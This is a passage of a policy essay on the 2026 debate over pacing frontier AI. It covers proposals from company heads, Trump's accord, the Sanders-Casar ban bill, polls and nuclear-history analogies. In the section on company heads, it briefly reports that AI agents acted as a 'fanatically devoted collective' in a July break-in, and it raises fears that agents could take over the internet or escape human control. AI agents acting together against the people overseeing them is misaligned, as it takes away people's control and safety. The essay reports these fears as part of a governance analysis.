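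This was partly because the employees asked for so little in the letter. They wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI, in an endorsement thezvi quotes, likewise placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nearly a quarter of the first signatories still stayed anonymous, so even this mild request may have felt risky to some of them.

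In September a few employees of AI companies supported a bill to ban superintelligence. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Another, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, thought the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that Scholz was not speaking for his employer.

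### What company heads have offered

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was already speeding up AI development and because OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" during the July break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

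Under his three-part plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk, who now runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

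On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wants companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models, and to wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days and that the authorities could block models they judged unsafe.

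According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days before they may help with research on future models, except for safety work. Even if training took no time at all, a company that had to wait before each new generation could complete only so many generations a year:

365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26

365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4

Training takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. The legal wait would still be a much tighter limit than Anthropic's own rule, but four to six generations a year would allow very fast progress. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objected that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

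Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They argued that even an AI system that shared human values perfectly could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the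 future.

They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the two men did not name anyone to check compliance or give governments a specific role.

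Altman has been a leading advocate of faster AI development, so his support for limits deserves some weight. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". But a shared limit would reduce the chance that a rival could overtake OpenAI while it was being careful, so Altman's position partly serves his company's interests.

A company's lobbying is a better guide than its essays to how much restraint it will accept. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and made it harder for the government to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make his own proposals a priority and to leave states largely free to adopt stronger rules.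 Bullock says he will change his mind about Anthropic if it then lobbies for a bill that would constrain it.

### How politicians have responded

President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know what researchers meant by the term. He wanted officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought it sounded better. His main argument concerns China. A week after the UN speech, he said at the White House that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

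On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei, Brockman and Musk, signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories did not promise to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

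Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill the week before. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people use the word for something well above human level, so the ban could cover systems that many researchers would not call superintelligent.

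Democrats then won the November elections by a wide margin. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects them to have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics, and Congress needs 67 there and 290 in the House to override a president's veto. If every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would still need these numbers of Republicans:

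To pass the Senate: 60 − 56 = 4

To override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

To override a veto in the House: 290 − 250 = 40

Wiblin thinks the first number is within reach but expects a veto to be hard to overcome without weakening the rules. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting AI employees who report dangers, and for adding rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Congress restricted chemical and biological weapons this way in the military procurement act of 1969.

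Other politicians have pressured the companies. Representative Ro Khanna said that Amodei's September plan did not go nearly far enough and called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws instead urged the companies to pace development together, and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei, meanwhile, said that companies could not legally do some of this without government support.

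China seems to regard American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares this to the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan. Amodei's proposal gives China some reason for suspicion, because he wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while still using export controls to restrict its access to advanced technology. The two governments have made some progress, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises the White House for setting up.

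The proposals differ in what they would limit and who would check that companies complied:

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | Not settled |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | All superintelligence, and advanced AI until rules exist | A new federal department |
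| White House accord, September | Dangerous behaviour by models, but not the pace of development | The companies, their boards and outside auditors |
| Amodei's outline, November | Unsafe models, and how soon a new one may help build the next | Public authorities and independent evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman's plan, November | How far AI may exceed human intelligence | Not settled |

### What the polls asked

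Americans seem to want more restraint than their government does. In polls Wiblin cites, 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development, and Republicans are almost as likely as others to agree. The Future of Life Institute's polling in 2025 found 64 per cent support for its proposed prohibition on superintelligence and 5 per cent for the status quo. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition, however, and people may find it easier to support a ban that scientists and the public could later lift.

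There is less information about what experts think. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 of them, from when models were much weaker. 98 per cent agreed that "AGI labs should run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", and 93 per cent thought the labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.)

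The respondents were not asked whom they trusted to restrain AI. The experts responded to statements about what labs should do, but someone can think a company should pause without trusting it to do so. A voter who wants the government to keep safety rules may also distrust the politicians who write them. So although the polls are good evidence that people want restraint, they are weak evidence about who should lead it. The demand may not be very strong either, since Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove voters in November.

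### What nuclear history has taught AI researchers

Many people in this debate draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so, covering the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and the regulation of nuclear power. Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software with thousands of ordinary uses and private companies build most of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly.

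Some authors borrow nuclear concepts for AI, while others mainly take warnings from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because both would be destroyed. In their version, no country would try to dominate the world through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its computing centres first. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who focus more on warnings, conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not accept an agreement that locks in another country's lead. They also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The early plans for international control of nuclear weapons also make it easier to discuss similarly ambitious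 ideas for AI seriously.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has been most practical on inspection. Inspectors cannot easily tell what a piece of software is for, but advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Mauricio Baker therefore argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking some nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that anyone can copy a released model without the chips that trained it.

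These are useful ideas, but they do not show that any particular form of restraint would work for AI. Hatz reviewed only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so authors who found nothing to learn from that history would mostly be missing from her sample. Barbara Geddes found the same selection problem in studies of economic growth. Hatz may still be right that the comparison is valuable, but her sample cannot show how often the comparison misleads. The works she reviewed also cover institutions and strategy much more than whether scientists, officials or protesters brought about nuclear restraint.

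### Four possible leaders

The recombinant DNA pause is the best precedent for leadership by scientists, because Paul Berg and his colleagues acted before any government did. But they could stop the work themselves because they ran their own laboratories. An AI researcher who wants to stop can only resign, and the company will carry on. This is probably why the employees asked their government for help in July instead of announcing a moratorium. In Mint, Rahul Matthan also argues that AI meets none of the five conditions that made the pause on mirror life possible.

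Employees have some bargaining power. Like the rulers Jacques Hymans studied, AI companies need willing experts, and they compete hard for a limited number of them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the same practice. Employees' bargaining power may not last, since Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems.

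Advocates of agreement between companies can point to DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. Company heads also know what their systems can do and can act faster than legislators. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that anyone who wants reliable influence must be the decision-maker. Amodei comes close to meeting this requirement, since he has a technical background and runs one of the companies that would have to slow down.

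But Amodei can make decisions only for Anthropic. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to hold back. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's refusal was enough to end Szilard's secrecy pact. DuPont avoided this problem by supporting rules that would also bind its competitors, and it expected to profit from selling substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example requires it to stay near the front of the race, which encourages its rivals to go faster.

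Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were already advising companies on this problem in November, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Even if the government granted an exemption, someone would have to check that companies kept their promises. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

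Governments can bind unwilling companies, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. But governments have often been the ones that most wanted a dangerous technology, as with the hydrogen bomb and Soviet germ weapons. Trump's position on AI is closer to Truman's in 1950 than to Nixon's in 1969. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, also objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without explaining who would control the officials with the power to shut it down.

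Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and use them to keep out smaller competitors. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear another form, in which officials approve dangerous models because nobody knows how to test them reliably. Legislators could reduce the risk of rules that are too strict for newcomers by applying them only to the largest developers, but without reliable tests the rules would still be too weak to stop dangerous models.

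Citizens have the strongest claim to a say, because they would bear much of the risk without having chosen it. Khanna complains that the heads of AI companies behave like priests speaking Latin. The Cambridge review board's rules for DNA experiments are good evidence that the subject is not too technical for the public. Protest can also force governments to pay attention, as it did over nuclear testing.

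However, the Cambridge board took about half a year to report, and the city stopped the riskiest experiments for part of that time. AI companies would have to pause too, or their models would change before a similar board finished. Somebody with authority over the companies would therefore have to act first. Jeffrey Knopf found that protesters seldom influence the terms of an agreement, so even if mass protest persuaded Congress to restrict AI, experts and officials would probably still decide which models the restrictions covered.

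### Which historical findings still apply to AI

Many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for the companies that restraint would affect. The physicists who protested in 1945 likewise worked for the Manhattan Project, and the scientists who persuaded DuPont were its own employees. These cases suggest that employers listen when they have something to gain, and even DuPont at first backed only a freeze. Warnings from AI companies' employees are also worth taking seriously, particularly when the employees support laws that would hurt their employers, but the companies will probably act first on the recommendations that least affect their business. Evaluators with inside access would help outsiders judge the companies' claims, but they would need to be independent of those companies.

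Private investment weakens the comparison with self-imposed research pauses much more. Universities had only begun to patent recombinant DNA when scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, whereas xAI has raised $20 billion in a single funding round and Anthropic has filed draft papers to go public. Matthew Cobb's advice to debate a technology before it becomes commercial has come too late for AI. The ozone case is more relevant because governments restrained a profitable industry, though that industry had substitutes to sell.

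Private ownership could also make restraint easier, because the US government can forbid an American company to train a model if Congress and the president agree. When Truman wanted a hydrogen bomb, no higher authority could forbid it. Homeland Security Newswire is therefore partly wrong to argue that governments could control nuclear technology more simply because states developed it.

AI experts disagree sharply about the danger. Amodei believes that careful companies can build powerful AI safely, while Scholz expects the current path to end in catastrophe. Such disagreement has not prevented restraint in the past. Governments agreed to limit CFCs while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. But disagreement lets leaders choose the experts they prefer, as American officials did in 1945 when they rejected the Franck Report. Agreement among experts would probably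 help the case for restraint in AI, but Truman's decision in 1950 shows that it might not be enough.

The value of AI to its owners matters most. Nixon gave up germ weapons that his generals hardly wanted, and the ozone treaty cost the United States little compared with what it gained. Frontier AI is more like the hydrogen bomb, because the companies and the president expect great benefits from it and fear that a rival will get it first. The history of weapons with little military value therefore offers only limited encouragement. A government may still restrain a valuable technology if it comes to see the danger as greater than the benefit, but the hydrogen bomb shows how hard it is to persuade a government of this during a race.

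A valuable technology is easier to restrain if its owners can keep most of what they want. Kennedy won the Senate's approval for the 1963 test ban by promising that American laboratories would go on developing weapons and testing them underground. Amodei offers a similar compromise, in which companies could continue to build better models but would have to wait before using each one to develop the next. A compromise like this has a much better chance of becoming law than a ban on superintelligence, but it might reduce the pressure for anything stronger, as the test ban seems to have done.
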